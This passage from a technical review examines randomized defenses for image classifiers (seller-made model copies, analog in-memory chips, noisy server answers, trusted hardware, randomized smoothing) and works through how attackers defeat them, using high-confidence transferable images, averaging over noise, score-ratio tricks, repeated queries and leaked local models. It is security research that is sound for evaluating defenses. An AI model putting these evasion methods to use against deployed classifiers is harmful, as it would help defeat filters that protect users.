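The attacker can then look for a picture that the original misreads with high confidence. For copies with mixed scores, it is possible to prove that such a picture fools every buyer. Suppose the scores are probabilities that add up to 1, and the original gives the wrong class a probability of p. In any copy, the wrong class scores at least p. A rival class scores most if its partner is the wrong class, and even then it can't exceed (1 − p) + αp. The wrong class must therefore win if

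p > (1 − p) + αp, which is the same as p > 1 / (2 − α).

With α = 0.8, the value Zhang and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, any picture that the original misclassifies with more than 83.3% confidence fools every copy, whatever the seller's random choices. The attacker doesn't need to know another buyer's seed or average over possible seeds. With the Carlini–Wagner attack, the attacker can aim directly for high confidence by using a larger κ.

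The adaptive attractors have the same weakness by design. When the original model is very confident, Zhang and colleagues set the attractors' weight just below the point where it would change the answer. They do this to keep the copies accurate, but every copy then also repeats the original's confident mistakes. Fixed attractors follow no such exact rule, but they change few answers on ordinary pictures, so they probably wouldn't change many confident wrong ones either.

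Reading the weights would also make the number of colluders less important. A buyer who has the original model and knows the rewriting method can generate thousands of copies with made-up seeds. The result of 15% with 40 copies therefore doesn't limit what one such buyer could do.

Separate training should hold up better, because removing the attractors from one copy exposes only that copy's network. An attack on other buyers then relies on ordinary transfer between models trained on the same pictures. Separately trained copies had replication rates of 5% to 27%, but those attacks made the smallest possible changes and used only the model's labels. An attacker who also had the training pictures could train their own models and attack them together. In *DeepMTD*, this raised success on an unseen model to between 38% and 52%, which is probably a better guide to the risk.

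### Who keeps the secret

The methods differ in where the secret is stored and in how much a single leak reveals.

| | Fork models made in the car | Copies trained separately by the seller | Copies rewritten from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who draws the random numbers | Each car, after delivery | The seller | The seller |
| Who has the finished model | That car only | The product, and the seller if it keeps a copy | The product, and the seller if it keeps the seed |
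| What one readable copy reveals about the others | Little beyond the known procedure | One more model to attack | The original model inside all of them |
| What a break-in at the maker could reveal | The factory model and training pictures | Every copy the seller has kept | The original model and every seed it has kept |
| How to replace a leaked copy | The car makes new models | The seller trains and sends a new one | The seller sends a new seed, but the original model is still known |

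When the car draws the numbers itself, there is no central list to steal. The attacker can read the fork models in their own car, but these are just more samples from a distribution they could already sample at home. However, the car needs the training pictures to make its models, and an attacker who extracts them along with the factory model has everything needed for the imitation attack.

Even an attacker who steals the models from the victim's own car can use them only until the car replaces them. *Sardino*, by Song, Yan and colleagues, describes a defense that renews its set of models while the system is running, to protect against theft of the set. Renewal doesn't help against an attack that works on most models the procedure could produce, because the new models come from the same distribution.

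A seller can delete the seeds after making the copies because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, it no longer needs them. But it might want to keep a record of them so that it can work out which buyer's copy an attack came from, since each copy's attractors leave traces in the adversarial examples made on it. This might deter buyers from launching attacks, but the records would also help anyone who stole them to attack every customer. If the seller computes all the seeds from one master key, a thief would need only that key.

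Neither approach seems to have been tested directly against stronger attacks in 2025 or 2026. The nearest recent work is about tracing copies of image generators whose weights the buyers can read. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that buyers can average the weights of their copies into a new model whose hidden mark no longer reliably matches any of theirs. The proposed defense makes such merged models work badly. It might also stop buyers from hiding the source of an attack, but they could still use their separate copies to prepare the attack.

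## An analog chip whose noise nobody can set

In the earlier cases, software computed the random numbers, so anyone with the seed could repeat them. An analog chip's noise comes from its physical components, which behave slightly differently from moment to moment, so its owner has no seed to fix. *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (Lammie, Büchel and colleagues, 2024) reports that an image classifier running on an IBM chip of this kind was harder to fool than the same network on digital hardware, even when the attacker had full access to the chip.

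### Weights stored as conductances

A neural network mostly multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results. A digital processor has to fetch the weights from memory first, which takes time and energy. IBM's chip avoids this by multiplying inside the memory. It stores each weight as a conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through a device. The devices contain a phase-change material, which can switch between a disordered and a crystalline state. Such a device can store more than two levels, according to *The Role of Phase-Change Memory in Edge Computing and Analog In-Memory Computing*, a review of the technology.

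The devices form a grid called a crossbar. The chip applies the inputs to the rows as voltages V_i. The current through each device is its voltage times its conductance G_ij, and the currents in a column add up:

I_j = Σ V_i · G_ij.

For example, voltages of 0.2 and 0.1 volts across conductances of 50 and 20 microsiemens give currents of 10 and 2 microamperes, and the column carries their sum, 12 microamperes. A conductance can't be negative, so the chip uses two devices for the positive part of each weight and two for the negative. The chip has 64 crossbars of 256 × 256 weights, about 4.2 million in all.

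### Noise that arises once and noise that recurs

Writing a conductance is inexact. A device meant to have 50 microsiemens may end up with 52, and it roughly keeps that error until someone rewrites it. Reading is inexact too. The conductance flickers and the amplifiers add noise of their own, so the same computation gives a slightly different current each time. For one column, we can write the result as

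y = (w + d + e) · x + o,

where w stands for the intended weights, d for the writing errors, e for the flicker and o for the noise at the output. In the terms used earlier, d is per-device randomness, while e and o are fresh randomness.

The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, because some of the flicker is slow and the conductances drift. In a simulation based on measurements of the chip, drift lowered the classifier's accuracy from 87.06% to 83.71% after a day and 80.87% after a week.

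### The chip compared with digital hardware

Lammie and colleagues trained a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10. They then retrained it with simulated noise so it would tolerate the chip's errors, and compared five versions.

| Version | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|
| Original network, floating-point arithmetic | 88.42% |
| Retrained network, floating-point arithmetic | 87.80% |
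| Retrained network, simulated digital chip with 4-bit weights | 86.56% |
| Retrained network, simulated analog chip | 84.85% |
| Retrained network, real analog chip | 84.31% |

The real chip was 4.11 points less accurate than the original network. To keep this loss from distorting the comparison, Lammie and colleagues counted an attack as a success only if the model had classified the unaltered picture correctly.

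They used the standard gradient attack and two others. The Square attack tries random changes to square patches and keeps those that help, and the OnePixel attack changes only a few pixels. To attack the real chip, they prepared the pictures on the simulated one. This corresponds to a remote attacker who has the weights and knows the type of chip, but can't measure the victim's chip.

All three attacks succeeded least often on the real chip. The results are curves over a range of attack strengths, so no single number measures the chip's advantage.

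Hidden noise can't explain all of the improvement over the original network. The retrained network was already more robust in ordinary arithmetic, and the simulated digital chip was more robust still, although both are deterministic. *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks* (2025) also found that training a network to tolerate hardware errors significantly improves its robustness. This part of the defense doesn't depend on a secret, and an attacker who copies the weights can't remove it.

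### Which noise mattered

To find out where the rest came from, Lammie and colleagues simulated one kind of noise at a time, adjusting each to lower accuracy by about 5 points. Noise at the output protected the model better than noise in the weights. Stronger noise protected it better but lowered accuracy more. The attack succeeded equally often whether the noise arose once or recurred.

They conclude that the noise's magnitude and type (whether its effect depends on the input) matter most, and that its location matters little. But the effect of weight noise always depended on the input in their experiment and the effect of output noise never did, so the experiment can't separate type from location.

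One-time noise may also be less secure than recurring noise. The two may protect equally well against an attacker who knows neither, but an error made in writing to the chip stays in place, so an attacker who has the chip can measure it.

### Attacks made on the chip itself

Lammie and colleagues also tested an attacker with full access to the chip. A gradient attack needs the weights that the chip really uses, w + d, which differ from those in the file. The attacker can estimate them as follows:

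1. Send 2,000 random inputs x_b through each crossbar and record the noisy outputs y_b.
2. Find the matrix Ĝ that best explains the outputs, by minimizing Σ ‖Ĝ x_b − y_b‖.
3. Run the picture through the chip and record the inputs to each layer and the final output.
4. Build a digital copy of the network, insert the estimated weights and recorded values, and compute the gradient on it.
5. Change the picture and return to step 3, repeating the weight measurements when the chip has drifted.

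Each column has 256 unknown weights, so 2,000 measurements are more than enough to average out the noise that changes with each computation. The resulting estimate includes the errors made when the weights were written to the chip, but it can't be used to predict the noise in the next computation.

The researchers could read the values between layers through their own software, but an outsider would have to probe the circuits or infer the values from a side channel, such as the chip's power use. The attack is also slow because each step depends on the result of the previous one, so the researchers ran it on only 1,000 test pictures.

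Pictures made on the real chip fooled it more often than pictures made on the simulation, but they succeeded less often than attacks made and tested on the simulated digital chip. The study again plots the success rates without giving numbers, so it is better evidence for this ranking than for how much access to the real chip helped.

A simulated attack on another technology, resistive memory, suggests that measuring the fixed errors can greatly help an attacker. Lv, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Variation Enhanced Attacks Against RRAM-based Neuromorphic Computing System*, started with pictures from a standard gradient attack. They computed the gradient once with the chip's errors and once without, then altered up to ten pixels where the two differed most. This raised the success rate to nearly 100%, even against a network with adversarial training. When they chose the ten pixels without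 the measured errors, the attack did only slightly better than the standard one.

### Did the attacks average over enough draws?

The attack on the real chip probably doesn't average the gradient over several runs. Lammie and colleagues describe it as running the picture through the chip once per step. They repeated the final tests ten times, which makes the measured success rate more precise but doesn't strengthen the attack.

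An attack that runs the model once per step can still average out the noise over many small steps, as it did against random resizing. Lammie and colleagues don't test whether more runs per step or more steps would have helped. Noise can also mislead the Square and OnePixel attacks, which compare scores from different runs and may keep a useless change because noise happened to improve its score in one run.

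The usual check is to fix the randomness, but nobody can do this on the physical chip because its recurring noise can't be turned off. A tester could still do it in the simulation by holding d, e and o constant and attacking the resulting deterministic model. Without that check or a stronger averaging attack, the robustness that remains under full access is best read as an upper limit.

### Does an attack work on only one chip?

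Lammie and colleagues say that pictures made on a chip are specific to it, and so of little use for attacking many devices at once. They report no test on a second chip. Their own results count against a strict version of the claim, because pictures made on the simulation, which had different random errors, sometimes fooled the real chip.

The claim is more plausible for attacks built around one chip's writing errors. Lv and colleagues found that their pictures disrupted the network when it had those errors but left its internal values nearly normal when it didn't. Such a picture would probably fail on a chip with different errors.

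But an attacker who wants to fool many chips can instead simulate thousands of them, each with its own writing errors and flicker, and use an averaging attack to find a picture that works on most of them. Similarly, an attacker can train sample models to imitate cars that retrain their own. All the chips still share the intended weights w, and a network that keeps 84% accuracy despite the noise must respond similarly on most of them.

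In *Hardware-Aware Model Inversion in Memristive Spiking Neural Networks*, Sorrentino, Covi and colleagues (2026) averaged over simulated hardware in this way for a different purpose, to reconstruct a typical picture of a class from the model. Their attacker knows the trained weights but can't read the chip's actual conductances. For a representative handwritten digit, the reconstruction's similarity to a real picture was 0.368 when the network ran digitally and 0.360 on the simulated analog hardware. The noise barely hindered this attack, but fooling a classifier may be harder because the altered picture has to stay close to the starting one, a constraint that reconstruction doesn't have.

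### Earlier work on memory crossbars

In an earlier simulation, *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks* (Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2020) measured how much access to the hardware can help an attacker who has the weights of a CIFAR-10 classifier. It compared attacks made with and without the crossbar. The table shows the accuracy that remained on the crossbar with the largest errors, for two limits on pixel changes.

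| Limit on pixel changes | Digital hardware | Crossbar, attack made on digital hardware | Crossbar, attack made with the crossbar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step out of 255 | 19.64% | 54.98% | 28.84% |
| 2 steps out of 255 | 0.51% | 17.22% | 1.87% |

When the attacker had access to the crossbar, its advantage over digital hardware fell from 35 points to 9 at the smaller limit, and from nearly 17 points to about 1 at the larger one. Above 2 steps, the crossbar no longer helped even against an attacker who ignored it. Most of the tests in earlier sections allowed 8 steps.

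An attack made on the wrong crossbar can work less well than one made on digital hardware. Against the crossbar with the smallest errors, the digital attack reduced the model's accuracy to 17.56%, while an attack made on the crossbar with the largest errors reduced it only to 43.45%. But against a crossbar with intermediate errors, the same mismatched attack reduced accuracy to 31.78%, compared with 46.12% for the digital attack. An attacker who isn't sure which hardware the victim has should therefore try several simulations.

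These results concern hidden hardware more than hidden random numbers. Roy and colleagues simulated errors caused by wires and other components, computing them from the voltages and conductances. They don't describe drawing new random values for each input. An attacker could learn such errors by buying the same type of chip, so by Kerckhoffs's principle a defense shouldn't rely on keeping them secret.

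In a later paper from the same group, *On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars*, Tao, Roy and colleagues (2021) agree that full access to the hardware "significantly diminishes" the gain. They also found that the hardware's errors reduce the accuracy of adversarially trained networks about twice as much as that of ordinary ones, which makes the two defenses harder to combine.

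Engineers are also trying to remove the noise that provides the protection. *Achieving high precision in analog in-memory computing systems* (Mannocci, Larelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews several methods, including error-correcting codes and splitting each number across several devices. Lammie and colleagues expect the chips to become less robust as they become more precise, and suggest that designers could add some noise back.

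### Running the weights somewhere else

The chip's owner can't set its noise, but can avoid it by running the extracted weights on an ordinary digital processor. The copy would be more accurate, since the retrained network got 87.80% of pictures right in floating-point arithmetic and 84.31% on the chip. The software that prepares a network for IBM's chip stores the tuned weights in floating-point form, so an attacker who obtained the stored weights wouldn't need to measure them on the chip.

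If the owner has only the chip, they can estimate the weights with the measurements described above. The memory keeps its contents when the power is off, so they can take their time. *Physical unclonable in-memory computing for simultaneous protecting private data* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design for resistive memory meant to protect both the model and the user's data.

Even on the chip itself, the owner can run the model on the same picture many times and keep the answer they want, or average the outputs to cancel most of the noise that changes from run to run. They can also overwrite the model's answer, as on any device they control.

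None of this lets the attacker control a victim's chip, so they still have to prepare a picture for noise they can't predict. Physical noise has an advantage here because it has no seed, whereas Prabhu and colleagues found that a software seed may be a default or easy to guess. But an attacker who once had access to the victim's chip might still know its writing errors.

### A random generator in protected hardware

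A designer could also hide a software seed from the owner in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that the rest of the device can't read or alter. ARM's TrustZone provides one on many phones. *TensorShield* (2025), which uses such an environment to protect models, assumes the attacker controls everything on the device outside it.

Researchers have mostly used these protected areas to hide the model. *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) describes the usual goal as reducing a white-box attacker to one who sees only the model's labels. Running the whole model inside can make it up to 50 times slower, so many designs protect only part of it. In *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments* (2023), the attacker searches their own copy of a model for adversarial examples to use on other people's copies. The protected area hides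 the layers the attacker needs to compute gradients. Both papers assume the area is secure and don't consider side-channel attacks.

Neither of them tests a hidden random generator, but the consequences of adding one seem clear. While the model can run only inside the protected area, the owner can't choose its random numbers. Once the weights leak, the owner can run a copy elsewhere with any seed, or without noise, and study the model without the original seed, which remains secret. Moving a victim's seed into protected hardware also adds little protection against a remote attacker, who normally couldn't read the victim's memory anyway.

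A hidden generator is more useful when someone other than the phone's owner relies on the result. Suppose a bank accepts a face check from a customer's phone only if the phone's protected area has signed the result. A dishonest customer may have the model's weights, but must submit a picture before the protected area draws its random numbers, and so is a committed attacker rather than a choosing one. The protected area would have to add the noise and make the final decision itself, since the customer could tamper with either step outside it.

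It would also have to limit retries, or the customer could resubmit a picture until a favorable draw came up. If restarting the phone returned the generator to an earlier state, the customer could make it repeat old draws. Recurring physical noise has no saved state to restore, so it would be a good source of new seeds.

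## Noisy answers from a server, repeated queries and a leaked local copy

A company can keep its model on its own server, where users can only send a picture and read the answer. The server then draws the random numbers, and no user can see or change them. Researchers have designed many noise defenses for this setting, meant to stop attackers who have no copy of the model and must learn about it from its answers.

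### Searching with nothing but answers

An attacker without the weights can't compute a gradient, but they can measure how the answers change. Suppose the server returns a score for each label. Let J(x) be the margin, meaning the score of the correct label minus the highest other score. The picture fools the model once J(x) falls below zero. The attacker adds a small random pattern u of size μ and computes

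g = [(J(x + μu) − J(x)) / μ] · u.

The average of g over many patterns approximates the gradient, so the attacker moves the picture in the opposite direction to shrink the margin. The Square attack, which researchers also used on IBM's analog chip, makes random changes and keeps any that lower the margin, without estimating the gradient. In *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026), it fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier on every test picture, with an average of 115 queries. Other attacks need only the label, but they usually take many more queries.

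Noise makes these comparisons unreliable. Suppose a change lowers the margin by 0.002, and the server adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each reported margin. An attacker who compares two answers will get the direction of the change wrong 44% of the time. Averaging ten answers for each picture reduces the error rate to 33%, and averaging 100 reduces it to 8%. This works like the averaging attack of earlier sections, except that every draw is now a query that the server can count, charge for or refuse.

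### Noise inside the model and noise on the scores

Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, add Gaussian noise to a model's internal values, in their experiments just before the final layer. They show that the attacker's chance of misjudging a change rises with

(ν/μ) · (‖∇_h J‖² / ‖∇_x J‖²).

Here ν is the variance of the defender's noise and μ is the variance of the attacker's change. The two gradients measure how strongly the margin responds to the internal values and to the pixels. The noise therefore works best in a layer to which the margin is very sensitive.

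The defense lowered the accuracy of one CIFAR-10 classifier, VGG19, from 96.28% to 94.93% on ordinary pictures. With 10,000 queries per picture, the Square attack reduced accuracy to 0.1% without the defense and 58.4% with it. When the attacker used the same number of queries to take fewer steps and average ten answers at each, the defended model's accuracy fell to 23.1%. Averaging didn't help an attack that estimates gradients. The defended model's accuracy was 77.9% without averaging and 86.0% with it, probably because such an attack already averages over many patterns and the repeated queries were wasted.

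Random logit scaling, a defense by Dashtbani and colleagues, changes only the reported scores. The server multiplies all the raw scores (logits) by one random number m, drawn anew for each query from a range such as 0.5 to 10. If the model gives two labels probabilities of 60% and 40%, m = 0.5 changes the 60% to 55%, and m = 5 changes it to 88%. The order of the labels never changes, so the defense doesn't reduce accuracy.

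The table gives the Square attack's success rate on a CIFAR-10 classifier. The ranges cover different settings of each defense, and the last row comes from a separate test.

| Answers averaged at each step | Random logit scaling | Other randomized defenses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36–40% | 57–59% |
| 5 | 41–51% | 66–77% |
| 10 | 43–55% | 70–83% |
| 100 | 72–74% | 84–85% |

Logit scaling did better than the alternatives in every row, but the attacker's success rate still roughly doubled between the first row and the last. Dashtbani and colleagues accept that an attacker with enough queries could remove the effect of the randomness.

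Comparing ratios of score differences may be a better attack than averaging. The server multiplies every raw score by the same number, which cancels out in such a ratio. With raw scores of 6, 4 and 1, the ratio (6 − 4)/(6 − 1) is 0.4. A multiplier of 3 turns the scores into 18, 12 and 3, and the ratio is still 0.4. The ratio reaches zero when the second label's score equals the first's, so an attacker could search for changes to the input that lower it, without any interference from the noise. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the method and receives the scaled raw scores, which is all this attack needs, but they tested averaging instead. If the server returned probabilities, the attacker could recover the ratio from their logarithms, unless the multiplier was so large that the probabilities were rounded to 0 or 1.

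### Two defenses that avoid randomness

Some designers have concluded that a server shouldn't give different answers to the same question. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) distorts the reported margin with a fixed rule. The rule divides the possible margins into intervals, each with an upper line that rises with the true margin and a lower line that falls. Narrow stripes within each interval determine which line the server uses, so a change that helps the attacker can raise or lower the reported margin.

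Fu and colleagues also studied a randomized version that picks a line by chance at each query, but rejected it for practical use. An attacker can repeat a query until two different answers appear. The larger one must come from the upper line, so the attacker can ignore the other and search as usual. They say that getting two different answers takes five queries on average when both lines are equally likely. The correct average is three, which makes the randomized version even easier to break than they thought. Each query after the first has an even chance of giving the other answer, so the attacker needs two more on average.

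With the fixed rule, repeating a query reveals nothing new. On one ImageNet classifier, the ordinary Square attack left 3.1% accuracy without the defense and 76.4% with it. The most successful of four attack variants, which sometimes accepts a worse picture to escape a dead end, left the defended model with 66.3%. But this variant is weak, since it left even the undefended model with 61.5%, so a better attack might reduce the defended model's accuracy much further.

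The formulas suggest that an attacker who knows the defense's settings can recover the true margin from one query, with or without randomness. In the tested version, each interval is 6 units long. In the first interval, the lower line covers reported margins from 0 to 1.8 and the upper line covers those from 1.8 to 6. The server would report a true margin of 3 as either 0.9 or 3.9, and the attacker can tell which line the number comes from and work back to 3. The defense therefore depends on keeping two fixed settings secret, the kind of secrecy Kerckhoffs's principle warns against relying on.

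*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) also uses a deterministic defense, because attackers can average noise away. For each picture, the server computes the direction that would help an attacker, then adjusts the scores to point the attacker elsewhere while keeping the top label and limiting the total distortion.

On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 queries per picture, this defense reduced the Square attack's success rate from 87.76% to 4.15% when the attack limited the overall size of the change, and from 99.38% to 30.71% when it limited the change to each pixel. The evidence about attackers who adapt to the defense is weaker. On an ImageNet model, the ordinary Square attack succeeded 33.83% of the time, compared with 24.04% for an attack that averaged ten answers and 30.12% for one that reversed direction when it got stuck. Averaging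 can't help against a defense without noise, so this test doesn't measure how well a suitable attack would do.

Logit scaling, the dashed line and gradient confusion all leave the top label unchanged, so none of them hinders an attacker who uses only labels. Noise inside the model can change the label, so it gives some protection. Nguyen and colleagues measured 15.4% accuracy with their defense against RayS, a label-only attack, and 0% without it.

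### Sending the same picture again

Noise that can change the label has a cost of its own, because it gives the attacker another chance with the same picture. This is the "nag factor" of Lucas and colleagues. Suppose a picture has a 5% chance of fooling the server on each try. The chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% after 20 tries, and 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4% after 100.

If the server had drawn its noise once and reused it, about 50 of 1,000 such pictures would get through, however often the attacker sent them. With fresh noise for each try, about 640 would get through within 20 tries and 994 within 100.

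Lucas and colleagues tested this on randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of a picture. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test picture and divided the results into groups, each counting as one vote. Groups of 100 gave 1,000 separate votes on each picture, enough to estimate how often a vote would go wrong. They compared these votes with a version that used the same noise every time. The randomized version's accuracy fell as the number of tries grew, while the fixed version's stayed level. This held at every group size, including the 100 copies used in the original design.

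The test used ordinary pictures without adversarial changes, so repetition alone caused the decline. Lucas and colleagues recommend that designers avoid randomness whenever possible.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the randomized server, because it allows the attacker only one picture. Against a fixed model, a real attacker whose picture failed would alter it and try again. A server could also compute its noise from the picture and a secret key, so identical pictures would always get the same answer. But changing one pixel would produce new noise, so the server would still have to limit the number of attempts.

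The operator of a randomized server therefore has to consider that noise makes it harder for an attacker to find a picture that works reliably, but also makes an unreliable picture more likely to get through by luck.

### Preparing the picture on a leaked copy

Attackers who have the server model's weights don't need to query the server repeatedly to find a picture that fools it. They can prepare the picture on a local copy with the noise turned off and send the server only the result. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), a study of transfer between models, describes attackers who do this with a different model and don't query the target beforehand. An exact copy suits this attack better than a different model does.

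One attempt is enough against the defenses that preserve the label. If the leaked copy misclassifies the image, the server computes and reports the same wrong label, however much it distorts the scores. The attacker doesn't need to know the random multiplier or the settings of the dashed line.

Noise inside the model could still change the answer, but designers keep it weak so that ordinary pictures get the right label. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the noisy model's average output equals the original model's output. They judge success by this average, and point out that a picture that fools the original therefore also counts as fooling the noisy model. An attacker who wants more certainty can look for a picture that the copy misclassifies with high confidence, or average over simulated noise.

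Servers can also look for long runs of similar queries, which both Nguyen and colleagues and Fu and colleagues mention as a separate defense. This check would not detect an attacker who sends only a single prepared picture.

### A server model that differs from the one on the phone

Companies often put a small model on phones and keep a larger one on the server. An attacker who extracts the small model doesn't have the larger one's weights, but the two models may be closely related. *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2022) measures how much the small model helps an attacker against the larger one.

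The target was a server model, a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10. The attacker could make up to 4,000 queries per picture, change each pixel value by at most 8 steps, and use the device model's gradients to guide the queries. The last column shows how much an attack prepared entirely on the device model reduced the server's accuracy, as a share of the reduction from an attack prepared on the server model itself.

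| Model the attacker holds | Average queries | Success with queries | Effect without queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,047 | 28% | – |
| Server model with weights rounded to 8 bits | 14 | 100% | 100% |
| Server model with about half its connections removed | 15 | 100% | 100% |
| Same design, trained separately | 864 | 82% | 66% |
| Smaller ResNet18, trained to imitate the server model | 752 | 85% | 70% |
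| MobileNetV2, trained separately | 656 | 87% | 72% |
| SqueezeNet, trained separately | 1,508 | 67% | 45% |

The cheapest way to make a device model is to round the original model's weights or remove connections, but the result is almost as useful to an attacker as the original. A separately trained model helps the attacker much less. It costs the company more, and Hong and colleagues note that a small model trained from scratch is often less accurate. Even a new model makes the attack easier than having none, though an attacker with suitable training data could make one without a leak.

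They also looked at two commercial services. The device models from Amazon's SageMaker Edge were functionally identical to the server models, and attacks succeeded about 100% of the time with fewer than 20 queries. The device model from Google's AutoML didn't help the query attack, which succeeded 20% of the time with it and 23% without it.

The AutoML result may understate the risk. The device model was in TensorFlow Lite, the same format as SafetyCore's, and Hong and colleagues approximated its gradients without the conversion method that Guyomard and colleagues later used. But Hong and colleagues mainly blame the cloud service's restriction to whole-number pixel values. Rounding can erase small changes, and better gradients wouldn't remove that obstacle.

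An attacker may also do better with a local model that has the same kind of defense as the server. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) compared defended and undefended local models. Against undefended CIFAR-10 targets, attacks made on undefended local models reduced accuracy by 49.2 points more, on average, than those made on the best of the defended ones. Against defended targets, the strongest attacks worked much better when the attacker's model was defended too. Just knowing whether the server uses a defense can therefore help an attacker choose a local model.

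Hong and colleagues propose training the device model a little further so that its gradients differ from the server model's. Attacks made on the device model then transferred to the server model 50–80% less often, and the attacker needed at least twice as many queries. The company doesn't have to change the server model or train a new device model from scratch.

None of these experiments added noise to the server's answers, but they suggest where noise could still help. An attacker whose device model is a rounded copy of the server's hardly needs queries, so noise would achieve little. If the models are less alike, the attacker still needs hundreds of queries to correct for the differences, and noise could make those queries less informative, as it does for an attacker with no local model. The benefit would be limited to pictures that don't transfer to the server on the first attempt.

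### Noise that hides training data or hinders copying

Noise in a server's answers can protect its model from being copied. A competitor can send a server thousands of inputs, record the answers, and train a copy on them. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) describes several older proposals for hindering this reverse engineering. In one, the server gives the correct label only 80% of the time. In another, it keeps several classifiers and chooses one at random for each input.

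Repeated queries weaken the first proposal. Suppose a spam filter with two labels gives its true verdict with probability 0.8, independently each time. An attacker who asks five times and takes the majority gets the true verdict about 94% of the time. Honest users, who ask once, get the wrong verdict on one message in five.

*Breaking TinyML* (2026) describes an attack that trains a copy of a small on-device model using only the labels the device returns. A copy that agrees with the original on about five out of six inputs is accurate enough to prepare adversarial examples that transfer to the original. Defenses that distort the scores but preserve the label don't interfere with this attack.

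Noise can also help hide the training data. Models often give higher confidence scores to examples from their training set, so an attacker can submit someone's record and use the score to guess whether it was in the set. Random changes to the score make the guess less reliable, at least until the attacker averages them out by repeating the query.

Both kinds of noise apply only to people who have to query the server. Someone who has extracted the weights already has the copy that the noise was meant to prevent, and can compute the exact score for any record. If they have only a related device model, the server's noise still protects whatever that model doesn't reveal, which is very little if the device model is a rounded copy of the server model.

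Noise added during training is different, because its effects are part of the weights. In differentially private training, the developer adds random numbers to the weight updates, which limits how much the weights can reveal about any one training record. That limit still holds after the weights leak, unless the attacker can reconstruct the random numbers by guessing the seed.

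## Majority votes over noisy copies, and what happens when the noise is predictable or tampered with

Most of the defenses so far classify a picture under a single random draw, so an attacker who knows the draw often has an advantage. Randomized smoothing depends less on any one draw because it classifies many noisy copies of the picture and takes a majority vote. It also has a mathematical guarantee that holds even if the attacker has the weights. But the guarantee applies to a vote over all possible noise, and a device can classify only a limited number of copies. If an attacker can predict or alter the noise in those copies, the guarantee no longer covers the device's answer.

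### A guarantee about all possible noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give after the addition of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Suppose f gives the most likely label with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Then g's answer can't change as long as the attacker's change to the picture is smaller than the radius

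R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which range from 0 to 1.

For example, suppose σ = 0.25 and f answers "cat" for 90% of noisy copies and "dog" for the other 10%. Then R = 0.125 · (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32. An attacker could change one pixel value by 81 steps out of 255, or 100 values by 8 steps each, and g would still answer "cat". This R is small compared with the changes allowed in earlier sections, where many attacks could change every value in a 32 × 32 color picture by 8 steps, a change of size 1.74.

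The proof looks for the worst possible f. Among all classifiers that answer "cat" for 90% of the copies, the one most easily fooled by a given change has a flat boundary at right angles to that change. For this classifier, a change of size d lowers the probability of "cat" to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ).

In the example, a change of size 0.2 lowers the majority class's share of the vote from 90% to 68%, and a change of size 0.32 lowers it to 50%, where the majority can flip. Any other classifier that starts at 90% keeps at least as large a share under the same changes.

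The proof depends on f only through these probabilities, so it holds even if the attacker knows the weights and the noise distribution and has unlimited time. There is also no single draw to hide, because g is defined over all possible draws.

The noise needed for this guarantee lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues used a classifier that labeled 67% of unaltered test pictures correctly, and they certified correct answers against every change up to size 0.5 for 49% of test pictures. Certifying against changes up to size 3 required heavier noise, which lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures to 44%, and they could certify correct answers for only 12%.

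### Counting a limited number of copies

Nobody can compute g exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues classify n noisy copies of the input and return the most common label, or abstain if its lead could be due to chance. They set the threshold for abstaining so that the probability of returning a label other than g's is at most α, usually 0.001.

With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the program abstained on 12% of pictures. Certifying a radius took 100,000 copies and 110 seconds. A phone would therefore probably run only the 100-copy vote, and the developer would measure typical radii in advance.

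An attacker can exploit abstentions even when the noise is secret. Cohen and colleagues point out that a change slightly smaller than R can leave the vote nearly tied, which makes the program abstain often. If a picture filter lets through everything it abstains on, the attacker can use such a change to get a picture past it.

The error rate α also depends on the order of events. If someone chooses the picture first and the device then draws the noise, the vote disagrees with g at most 1 time in 1,000. For any particular draw, some pictures may still get the wrong vote. A committed attacker can't know which ones, but an informed attacker can look for them.

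Suppose an attacker who knows the seed tests 1,000 altered pictures, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a wrong vote. The chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

This estimate is unrealistic because similar pictures tend to get similar votes and most have a much smaller chance of error. But a real attacker would use gradients instead of testing pictures at random. Once the noise is known, the vote is a deterministic model that combines 100 fixed copies, and the theorem about g doesn't protect it.

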